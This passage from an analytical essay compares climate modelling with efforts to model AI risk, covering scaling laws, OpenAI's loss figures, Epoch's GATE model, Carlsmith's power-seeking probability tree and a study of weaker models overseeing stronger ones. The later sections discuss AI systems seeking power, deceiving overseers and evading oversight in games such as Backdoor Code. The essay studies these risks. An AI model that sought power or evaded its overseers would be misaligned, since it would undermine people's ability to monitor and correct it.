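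These results contradict Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree about the AI and not about the economics. A later survey, conducted in February 2026, supports Karger and colleagues. Its respondents thought rapid progress was more likely, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.

The 5% is probably a little low. The economists gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, so Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. A rough calculation that keeps all three separate, using the median forecasts and average probabilities, gives about 8.5%. Weighting the three equally raises the share to about 10%, which is still small.

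Other limits are harder to correct for. Two economists may have imagined different systems when they read the word "rapid", so some of their disagreement about economics may have been about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because most people who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming better software and worse robots. Much of each economist's own uncertainty about growth must also come from factors other than AI, such as wars, recessions and an ageing population.

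### The same calculation for climate

Climate scientists did a similar calculation much earlier. *The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) split the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts: natural fluctuations, differences between climate models and differences between emissions scenarios. *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) repeated this with newer models, including 21 from CMIP6.

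Natural fluctuations are the largest source of uncertainty in projections of global temperature for the first years. Differences between models are then the largest source until about mid-century, followed by the choice of scenario. This order is the same for the CMIP6 models as for the previous generation, although the CMIP6 models differ more from each other. The CMIP6 estimate used scenarios up to SSP5-8.5, so the choice of scenario would probably account for a smaller share of the uncertainty with the narrower CMIP7 set.

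The economists' forecasts stop at 2050, so it would be unfair to compare their 5% with climate projections for 2100. Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* that the scenario share in climate is also small over the first 30 years or so. In Lehner and colleagues' CMIP6 results for local temperature, differences between models account for an average of 65% of the uncertainty four decades ahead and 45% eight decades ahead. Over the same time span, then, the AI figure is lower than the climate figure, but not extremely so.

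The choice of emissions scenario matters more with time in climate projections, as the scenarios keep diverging for the whole century. We can't tell from the economists' 2050 figures whether the same would be true for AI, because the three AI scenarios describe only what AI can do by 2030. Respondents had to imagine the following 20 years of AI, and differences in what they imagined count as variance within a scenario.

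For global rainfall, differences between the CMIP6 models, rather than between emissions scenarios, are the largest source of uncertainty all century, and still account for more than 60% of the total in the last decade. Climate scientists agree much less about how rainfall responds to a given amount of CO2 than about how temperature does. Economists seem to disagree in a similar way about how a given advance in AI would affect growth.

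Another difference is that Hawkins and Sutton split the output of models, while Karger and colleagues split people's judgments. If two climate models disagree about rainfall, researchers can look for the equations responsible and compare both models with measurements. They can also read economists' reasons for disagreeing about growth in a world with superhuman AI, but they can't check those reasons against such a world because none exists.

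### Why the level of capability settles little

The Statement on Superintelligence concerns a single level of capability, so everyone who debates its condition is assuming the same scenario. They can still disagree about the consequences, and Karger and colleagues found that kind of disagreement to be much larger. Two researchers could accept every score in the OECD's superintelligence variant, yet one might expect human extinction and the other cures for most diseases, and the variant would give them no way to find out who is right.

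Economic growth is only a rough guide to danger, though. Capability probably matters more for catastrophe than for GDP, because a system that can't plan or act for long can't do much damage on its own. A study of catastrophic risk with scenarios ranging from the chatbots of 2025 to superintelligence might well find large differences between them, but mostly because superintelligence is riskier than a chatbot, which few people dispute. The study wouldn't show whether anyone could build superintelligence safely.

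The economists were also least certain about growth in the scenario with the most capable AI. The standard deviation of their growth forecasts for 2030 was about 2.0 percentage points in the rapid scenario, compared with 1.4 in the slow and moderate scenarios together. Superintelligence would be more capable than the AI in the rapid scenario, so they would probably be even less certain about its effect on growth.

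### What a better set would fix

A more useful set would specify only the conditions under which developers build and run a system. Researchers would then use a model to predict the system's behaviour. At least four conditions seem important.

Computing power is the easiest part of a scenario to put into numbers. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that training runs in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 did. But computing power is a less stable unit than a tonne of CO2, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this efficiency improves about threefold a year, but the rate could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. Over three years, that range compounds to a saving of between 8-fold and 216-fold, so a scenario would need a path for efficiency as well as for computing power.

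A scenario should include autonomy because, as the OECD's interviewees noted, the amount of human involvement is partly a design choice. It could state how long systems work without anyone checking, and whether they can spend money, use the internet or change their own training.

The training method probably affects what a system ends up trying to do. Developers used to train language models mainly to predict text, and now also reward them for correct answers, especially in mathematics and programming. A system trained mostly through rewards may behave quite differently from one trained mostly to imitate human writing, even if their test scores are the same. The scenario should specify how much of each kind of training the system received and what was rewarded.

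The number of developers affects how much time each one has for safety work. A project with no rivals can delay a release for a year to run more tests. Five companies whose progress is only a few weeks apart will find that much harder, and each may expect the others not to wait.

One such scenario might be set in 2032, when three rival companies each train a system with 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4. Most of the training rewards finished projects, and the systems then work for a month at a time without human review. A second scenario could differ only in that people check the work every day. If a model gave different results for the two, the difference would be due to the checking. The climate set already has pairs like this, such as Medium and Medium-to-Low.

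These may be the wrong four conditions. Climate researchers know from physics which few inputs their models need from a scenario, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what makes a superintelligent system safe or dangerous. A training detail that nobody thought to record could matter more than the number of companies or the size of their computers.

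## What a climate model computes

A climate model calculates how much energy reaches the Earth from the Sun, how much leaves, and how the difference changes the temperature. For the global average temperature, a one-line version of this calculation gets quite close to the results of the largest models.

### The energy balance

The Earth absorbs sunlight and sends energy back to space as heat radiation. The two flows are equal in a climate that is neither warming nor cooling. Extra CO2 lets less heat escape, so the planet warms. A warmer planet radiates more, as the IPCC explains, and the warming continues until the flows balance again. As an equation:

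N = F − λT

N is the net heat flow into the planet. F is the radiative forcing, the change in the energy balance caused by an outside driver such as CO2. Both are in watts per square metre. T is the warming in °C, and λ (lambda) is the feedback strength, meaning how much more energy the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. When the planet stops warming, N is zero, so F = λT and the eventual warming is:

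T = F/λ

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 in the air. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the last IPCC assessment, estimates the forcing from doubled CO2 at 3.93 watts per square metre, give or take 0.47. Its best estimate of the sensitivity is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. The two central estimates imply that λ is about 1.3 (3.93 ÷ 3).

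If only the temperature changed, the planet would lose about 3.2 watts more per square metre for each degree of warming, and doubled CO2 would cause only 1.2 °C of warming (3.93 ÷ 3.2). The other 1.8 °C comes from feedbacks, which are changes caused by warming that then increase or reduce it. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting sea ice uncovers dark water, which absorbs more sunlight.

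Clouds are the largest source of uncertainty. Forster and colleagues add up the estimated feedbacks and get a λ of 1.16, which gives a sensitivity of 3.4 °C. In that sum, clouds lower λ by 0.42, but they could lower it by as much as 0.94 or raise it by 0.10. With everything else held fixed, those two extremes give sensitivities of 6.1 °C and 2.3 °C. Both extremes change λ by the same amount, but because λ is in the denominator, the lower λ adds almost 3 °C to the sensitivity and the higher λ removes only about 1 °C. This is one reason very high sensitivities are hard to rule out.

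The full warming takes centuries because the ocean absorbs about 91% of the extra energy. From 2006 to 2018, N averaged 0.79 watts per square metre. If the forcing had stayed constant after that, the planet would still have warmed by about another 0.6 °C (0.79 ÷ 1.3).

While the forcing rises, the ocean takes up heat roughly in proportion to the warming. Replacing N with κT, where κ (kappa) is the heat uptake per degree of warming, gives T = F/(κ + λ). *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports that κ + λ averages about 2 in climate models. Human activity had caused a forcing of 2.72 watts per square metre by 2019, so the formula gives 1.36 °C of warming. Forster and colleagues calculated 1.29 °C with a more detailed method.

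### What full models add

The equation can't show where rain will fall, and its user has to supply λ. Full climate models divide the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and calculate how air, water and heat move from cell to cell. This simulation largely determines the model's value of λ.

The cells are typically 25 to 300 km wide, so most clouds are too small for the grid to represent directly. Modellers represent them with parameterisations, formulas that estimate the combined effect of a small process from average conditions in the cell. A simple one uses a cell's temperature and humidity to estimate how much of it is cloudy. A more elaborate one treats all the cumulus clouds in a cell as a single plume of warm, moist air. These formulas contain parameters, numbers that neither theory nor measurement can determine precisely at the scale of a cell.

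| Part of the model | Basis | What modellers approximate or fit |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of air, water and heat | Conservation of energy, mass and momentum | Turbulence and the drag of mountains, where these are smaller than a cell |
| Heat trapped by CO2 | Physics of radiation and measured properties of the gas | Shortcuts that save computing time |
| Clouds and rain | Some physics and some observed patterns | How fast ice crystals fall, how quickly droplets turn into rain, how clouds mix with the air around them |
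| Snow and sea ice | Some physics and some observed patterns | How much sunlight they reflect |
| Plants and soil | Mostly observed patterns | How they exchange water and carbon with the air |

The equations in the first row express physical laws, but a computer can only solve them approximately. Hourdin and colleagues note that it is difficult even to make the simulated atmosphere conserve energy exactly.

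### How modellers tune the fitted parts

Tuning means choosing values for the uncertain parameters so that the model matches selected observations. Modellers need to do this because small errors in clouds have large effects. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre overall, and scientists know this figure only to within several watts. An error of one watt, 5% of the total, typically shifts a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C.

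Modellers usually start with the atmosphere alone and set the sea surface to its observed temperatures. They adjust a few parameters until the energy coming in roughly matches the energy going out, then connect the ocean and check that the temperature is still realistic. They often adjust how fast ice crystals fall. Faster-falling crystals leave less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and also loses more heat. In the models that Hourdin and colleagues compared, the target for both absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat was about 240 watts per square metre.

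Of 23 modelling centres that answered a 2014 survey, 22 said they adjusted parameters this way. They disagreed about whether to use 20th-century warming as a target. About 35% rated it very important or decisive, while 30% would not consider it at all.

The centres that ignore it have a good reason, because a model can match past warming through two errors that cancel out. Aerosols are small particles, many of them from pollution, that cool the planet on balance. Forster and colleagues estimate aerosol forcing at −1.1 watts per square metre, with a range of −1.7 to −0.4. Imagine two models in which greenhouse gases have so far added 3 watts per square metre. In the first, aerosols cancel 1 watt and κ + λ is 2, so the planet has warmed by 1 °C. In the second, aerosols cancel 1.5 watts and κ + λ is 1.5, so the planet has also warmed by 1 °C. If greenhouse forcing later reaches 5 watts and the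 aerosols are gone, the first model gives 2.5 °C of warming and the second gives 3.3 °C.

Something similar could have happened with a real model, CM3, from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. It produced too little warming over the 20th century because its aerosols had a strong cooling effect through clouds. After the model was complete, researchers found they could get realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn into rain at a smaller size, but that size was smaller than observations support.

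Statistical methods can make tuning more systematic, though modellers still have to decide which observations matter most. In history matching, for example, they rule out parameter values that give unacceptable results and keep all the others, instead of searching for a single best set. Hourdin, Roehrig and colleagues (2020) calibrated a global model with an automatic tool and found that it helped to start with a single column of air.

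Until recently, modelling groups often said little about their tuning, and CMIP5 didn't require them to document it. Hourdin and colleagues suspect that some modellers saw tuning as tinkering, or worried that disclosing it would help people who doubt climate projections. Disclosure seems better, because a good match with observations is much weaker evidence for a model if its developers tuned it to those observations.

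### A projection by hand

The warming caused by CO2 is nearly proportional to the total amount emitted. In 2021 the IPCC estimated the warming at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. With this figure, a reader can work out a rough projection for two of the CMIP7 scenarios by hand, starting from the 1.37 °C of warming that people had caused by 2025, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026).

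| Step | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Net CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | 2,814 | 3,820 |
| Warming from that CO2, at 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes | 1.27 °C | 1.72 °C |
| Human-caused warming by 2025 | 1.37 °C | 1.37 °C |
| Total by hand | 2.6 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Published median for 2100 | 2.9 °C | 3.3 °C |

The hand calculation falls short by 0.2 to 0.3 °C, probably because it leaves out future changes in everything except CO2. Methane and other greenhouse gases add warming, and cleaner air reduces the cooling from aerosols. In the scenarios the IPCC used in 2021, changes in methane, aerosols and the gases that form ozone had a net warming effect. The calculation also counts the CO2 emitted in 2024 and 2025 twice, since those emissions already contributed to the 1.37 °C. Correcting for this would lower both totals by about 0.04 °C and widen the gap slightly.

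The close match shows that anyone can roughly check a projection of global temperature, but it does not independently confirm the published figures. Hausfather's simple climate model was calibrated to match the IPCC's assessed sensitivity as well as past warming and ocean heat, so both methods depend on much of the same evidence.

The IPCC found little evidence that the proportional rule works once the world removes more CO2 than it emits, so the rule would be unreliable for the later decades of the Low-to-Negative scenario.

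### From many models to one range

The simplest way to combine climate models is to average their results and treat the spread as the uncertainty. This weights every model equally, including any whose climate sensitivity conflicts with other evidence. In 2021 the IPCC for the first time built its range for future global temperature by combining the model projections with a comparison of the models' past warming to observations and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity.

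Forster and colleagues assessed sensitivity using four lines of evidence. The first is the sum of the individual feedbacks, as in the calculation with clouds above. The second is the warming that instruments have measured since the 19th century. This warming gives a firm lower limit but no upper one, because the pattern of ocean warming is likely to change and make the feedbacks more amplifying. The third is paleoclimate, including ice ages and periods much warmer than today. The fourth is "emergent constraints", relationships across many models between sensitivity and something scientists can observe now.

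These lines of evidence overlap, since climate models contribute to more than one of them. But they have different weaknesses, so a mistake about clouds, for example, would not distort the temperature record. All four help rule out a sensitivity below 1.5 °C. Together they narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4 °C, half as wide as the previous assessment's 1.5–4.5 °C. They could not rule out values above 5 °C.

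"Likely" has a fixed meaning here. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out this scale:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

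The true value has up to a one-in-three chance of falling outside a likely range. The very likely range for climate sensitivity is 2 to 5 °C, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of a value above 5 °C. In Hausfather's runs, the Medium scenario has about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100, which fits the IPCC's term "very unlikely".

These probabilities can come from statistics, models or expert judgment. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become too confident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them.

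IPCC authors rate their confidence in findings from very low to very high, separately from these probabilities. For example, Forster and colleagues have high confidence in the lower end of the very likely range for climate sensitivity, but only medium confidence in the upper end.

When scientists understand a process poorly or can't measure it, the guidance tells authors to describe the evidence and agreement without giving even a level of confidence. It forbids using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. An author who followed these rules might well decline to put a number on the risk from superintelligence.

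A likelihood attached to a projection applies only within its scenario. In 2021, for example, the IPCC judged that warming by 2081–2100 would very likely be between 2.1 and 3.5 °C under SSP2-4.5, a middle scenario in the old set.

### What carries over to a new climate

No one has measured a world with cities, farms and 4 °C of warming, but energy will still be conserved there and CO2 will still absorb heat radiation. Modellers can rely on these parts of a model without data from that world because the laws were not derived from observations of today's climate.

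The fitted parts have no such guarantee. A fall speed for ice crystals that gives the right energy balance today might give the wrong one in a much warmer atmosphere. Even λ is not constant. Forster and colleagues expect it to shrink as the planet warms, so an estimate based on today's climate would understate later warming.

An experiment by Rowlands and colleagues in 2012, which the IPCC chapter describes, shows how much the fitted parts can matter. They ran several thousand versions of one climate model with different settings for clouds, forcing and ocean mixing, and kept only those that had a reasonable present climate and matched the observed warming. Under a single emissions scenario, these versions still projected from 1.4 to 3 °C of warming by 2050, compared with the 1961–1990 average. Most of the difference between them came from clouds.

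All those versions obeyed the same conservation laws, and all of them warmed. The laws limit how a model can go wrong, though they don't determine the exact amount of warming. Any extra heat has to warm something, melt something or escape to space, and scientists can check for each of these.

A purely fitted model has no such limits. Human-caused warming rose at 0.27 °C per decade over 2016–2025, and a straight line at that rate reaches 3.4 °C in 2100. That is close to the published figure for the High scenario, but the line is the same for the Very Low scenario, where Hausfather's figure is 1.6 °C. The line doesn't represent emissions, so it can't show what would happen if they fell. Extending a trend in AI capability to superintelligence has the same problem, unless some known principle would still hold for systems far more capable than today's.

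## Candidate models of superintelligence

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that people who feared extinction from AI had no model of how it would happen. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post about the episode, quotes him as saying that anyone can look at models of COVID or climate change, judge them and see them tested against data, but that after about 20 years of serious discussion of AI, "there isn't a single model done". (X-risk is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) The episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, adds that he thought people worried about AI were too willing to give the state more power over a risk that was far from certain.

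Cowen's complaint was already wrong if taken literally, because the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had released a six-step calculation of the risk in 2021. But its numbers were Carlsmith's own judgments, and Cowen wanted something that data could contradict.

### Replies to Cowen

One person who replied on the forum had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The modeller sent it to Cowen and reported that they both thought it was cool but not evidence. That seems right, because a simulation like this mostly shows the consequences of its own rules, and nobody had measured whether real systems follow them.

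Another commenter thought that any mathematics at this stage would be "pretense of knowledge", a phrase from the title of Friedrich Hayek's Nobel lecture. On this view, nobody knows which technical path AI will take or what goals a superintelligent system would have, so any equation would look more precise than current knowledge allows.

Another reply is that some causal claims are hard to express well as equations. In 1935 the Queensland sugar industry released cane toads to eat the beetles in its fields. The retired entomologist Walter Froggatt warned soon afterwards that the toad, which had no local enemies, ate almost anything and bred all year, might become as great a pest as the rabbit. Froggatt had no trend to extrapolate, because Australia had never had toads, but his causal reasoning was correct.

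Still, a causal story without numbers is hard to assess in advance. Most introduced species never become serious pests, yet a good naturalist could have told a worrying story about many of them. Cowen could fairly ask how to distinguish a correct warning like Froggatt's from a story that is merely persuasive.

Climate science doesn't fully meet Cowen's standard either, because it relies on scenarios for what governments will do. The equivalent for AI would be a model that starts from how developers build and train a system and calculates what the system can do and how it will behave. That is a narrower request than Cowen's. Several studies attempt some of this.

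### Scaling laws

The best-tested candidate is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the most widely used version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The other letters on the right are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

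L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute it. If the model is given "I really like" and the actual next word is "chocolate", the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 25% gives 1.39. L is the average of these losses over every token in the test text.

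Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For their model Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.937. Increasing both the weights and the training text tenfold would lower the loss to 1.814, and another tenfold increase would lower it to 1.752. Each increase takes about 100 times as much computing power, but the first reduces the loss by 0.12 and the second by only 0.06.

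This is useful to developers because they can train small models cheaply and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic who also worked on the first scaling laws for language models, calls loss an excellent research tool for this reason. (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is otherwise mostly about its limits.)

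Extrapolating the formula is riskier. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered much of Hoffmann's data from a chart and refitted the formula. They estimated E, the floor on loss for a model of any size, at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The two fits nearly agree on Chinchilla's loss, but for a model ten times its size, the original fit predicts a loss slightly below the second fit's floor.

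The formula's output is also far from what people want to know about superintelligence. Better prediction of text doesn't translate predictably into skills, even on simple tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests and attributed much of the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%, while a larger model gives them 35% and 40%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. To predict test scores, a researcher would have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale, which the formula doesn't cover.

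The formula for loss is even less useful for predicting a model's conduct. A model lowers its loss by predicting whatever people wrote, so imitating a swindler's emails well helps as much as imitating an honest accountant's. Developers then change the model's behaviour in later training, and the formula has no term for that.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's loss figures on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that tracking progress in text prediction is key to understanding advances in AI, and proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Developers could agree on a level of loss and promise not to go below it until they can understand and monitor their systems well enough.

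The loss figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to them, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is the source of METR's sevenfold figure.

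杨 (2026), a Chinese news article titled *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, models started solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Getting from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes one year at the later rate.

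If model size and data grow steadily, the scaling formula predicts that progress slows down. What happened in 2026 doesn't show that the formula is wrong, because it predicts loss from the number of weights and the amount of text, while OpenAI plotted loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, which would be a much better test. If OpenAI suddenly used far more computing power, the old formula might still hold. If it found better training methods, A, B and the exponents have changed, and a fit to older models would give misleading predictions for newer ones.

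LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI struggled to scale up this part of training for about two years, then released a model around March that combined the gains from two years of ordinary research. On this account, the steep line shows a company catching up and would not continue for long. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might instead come from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that the sample of test code is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

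Gw's explanation for the size of the jump seems the most likely of these. But it doesn't show that the next jump will be smaller, because researchers may keep finding better methods, particularly if AI systems help.

The record also shows how loosely loss tracks ability. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and its successful attempts become more likely. Anthropic's comparison, as set out in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these values for OpenAI models, with a general index of capability in the last column:

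| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but is much less capable than o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

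In 2026, conversely, loss broke from its trend while two broad indices of capability stayed on theirs. On 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Pachocki's post matches levels of loss with the abilities that appeared there, but only after the fact. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. At losses from 0.68 to 0.70, which OpenAI has yet to reach, Pachocki expects new abilities that people don't yet have tests for. A climate modeller in this position would know how much CO2 to expect but not whether it would affect temperature, rainfall or something nobody had thought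 to measure.

### GATE

Epoch AI has built a model that goes from computing power to the whole economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calls itself an integrated assessment model, like the models that produce climate scenarios. It has three modules:

- The AI development module takes in spending on chips, data centres and research. It calculates "effective compute", which is the amount of computing power adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it.
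- The automation module converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and into the number of digital workers available for those tasks.
- The macroeconomic module combines AI and human labour with machines and buildings to produce output. Some of that output pays for more AI, so the loop starts again.

If a company doubles its chips and also finds a method that needs half as much computing for the same result, its effective compute rises fourfold. In the second module, that increase automates more tasks. GATE's users can change how much effective compute full automation requires, how hard it is to replace people in the remaining tasks, and how quickly investors can build new factories. They can also choose whether workers whose tasks are automated all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good.

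Epoch acknowledges several simplifications in its model. The model omits the supply and quality of training data. It represents algorithmic progress as a single number, although some methods help large models much more than small ones. The list of work tasks is fixed, so no new kinds of job appear. The model also excludes productivity growth from causes unrelated to AI.

In GATE, an imaginary planner makes every decision about saving and investment to maximize consumption over time, giving less weight to consumption further in the future. Epoch chose this simplification to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. Because the planner has no rivals, GATE can't show how competition affects safety work.

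None of the three modules has a variable for misaligned behaviour, and neither do the two optional additions, which cover investors' uncertainty about automation and the benefits of research that its funders don't capture. In the model, an AI system that becomes able to do a task does it, and output rises. The model allows for energy shortages and for the heat that very large amounts of computing would produce, but not for a system that pursues something its owners didn't want.

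Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) adds extinction to an economic growth model and examines how much risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. The model can help someone decide what to do about the danger from AI, but they have to supply their own estimate of that danger.

GATE therefore corresponds to an earlier step in the climate method than a model of superintelligence would. It could give AI researchers a consistent path for computing power and automation, as its climate counterparts do for emissions. No model yet takes such a path as input and calculates how the AI systems would behave.

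### Carlsmith's probability tree

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* directly addresses how AI systems might behave. It splits the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The systems it considers are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
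|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, over a trillion dollars' worth | 65% | 14% |
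| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

The tree makes it easy to find where two people disagree, but the total varies widely with the probabilities chosen. Doubling the third and fifth probabilities to 80% raises the total to 21%, while lowering both to 10% reduces it to 0.3%. All these values are within the range that informed people hold, and no measurement rules out either pair. Carlsmith's reviewers gave totals from far below 1% to over 75%.

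AI progress has made some premises easier to judge. A reader who is now certain of the first two can set them to 100%, which raises the overall estimate to about 10% if the others stay the same. But this progress is evidence about capability. Premises three to five concern how AI systems would behave and how well people would respond, and they remain guesses about systems that don't exist.

Multiplying six probabilities can also mislead. Someone who gives each premise a modest-sounding probability will always get a small result, and may forget to raise the later probabilities to allow for the earlier premises being true. For example, after supposing that power-seeking systems did a trillion dollars of damage, they should imagine that world in detail before deciding whether people could still contain the systems. The tree also covers only one route to disaster. If a second, independent route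 also had a 5% chance, the combined risk would be nearly 10%. One reply to Cowen on the forum mentioned Carlsmith's model but thought that a chain of conditions didn't fit this risk.

In the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and colleagues (2022) drew a much larger diagram of which claims about AI depend on which others, from hardware progress to whether developers would notice a misaligned system in time. Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander then built a working version of Carlsmith's argument in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023). Users can enter their own estimates, as single numbers or ranges, and see how the result changes.

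This is a better tool than a table because a technical model, where one exists, can replace a guess. Something like GATE could supply the first premise. But no comparable model can supply the third, so the result is still a guess even if a computer combines the premises correctly. Cowen probably wouldn't count it as tested against data, and with good reason.

### Oversight across a gap in ability

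*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, measures part of what the later premises describe, namely how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may have to rely on AI to check systems they can't check themselves.

They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. The weaker side's expected score depends only on the difference in ratings:

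chance of success = 1/(1 + 10<sup>gap/400</sup>)

With no gap, the chance is 50%. With a gap of 400 points it is 9%, and with 800 it is 1%.

Engels and colleagues had language models of different strengths play four games that imitate oversight, with one model as the overseer and another trying to get past it. They measured each model's general ability by public ratings based on which chatbot answers people prefer. For each game, they fitted curves relating general ability to skill at overseeing and at evading oversight. Each curve is flat for models too weak to play properly, rises in a straight line for stronger ones, and flattens again when extra ability no longer helps.

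The most important factors are how quickly skill at evasion and skill at oversight rise with general ability. If evasion rises faster, supervision gets harder even when the overseer and the system it supervises gain the same amount of general ability.

Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if developers worked in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. With the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates for a total gap of 400 points:

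| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game with hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, a search for a planted flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The last two rates are barely above the 9% that the basic formula gives for a weaker player with no special advantage. The rates fall further for larger gaps.

Dividing the gap into steps helps only if the overseer already has some advantage. Suppose the total gap is 800 points and the overseer's position gives it a 400-point advantage in every contest. With a single step, the overseer succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each succeeds 50% of the time, so both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps of 200 points raise the overall success rate to 33%, but eight steps of 100 lower it to 27% because there are eight chances to fail. Without the 400-point advantage, two steps succeed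 less often than one.

This comes closer than Carlsmith's tree to what Cowen asked for. It has an equation with measured inputs, and results from a new pair of models could prove it wrong. But it assumes the behavior that people most want to predict, since the rules of the game require the stronger model to try to evade oversight. It estimates the chance of catching a system that misbehaves, and a separate model would have to estimate the chance that the system misbehaves at all.

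The rating scale is another problem, because nobody knows what rating a superintelligence would have, and people who vote on chatbot answers might not be able to tell a superb answer from an even better one. At the second flat part of the curve, the success rate keeps falling if overseers stop improving first, but recovers if the system they oversee stops first. Experiments with today's models can't show which would happen at much higher levels.

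### What training instils

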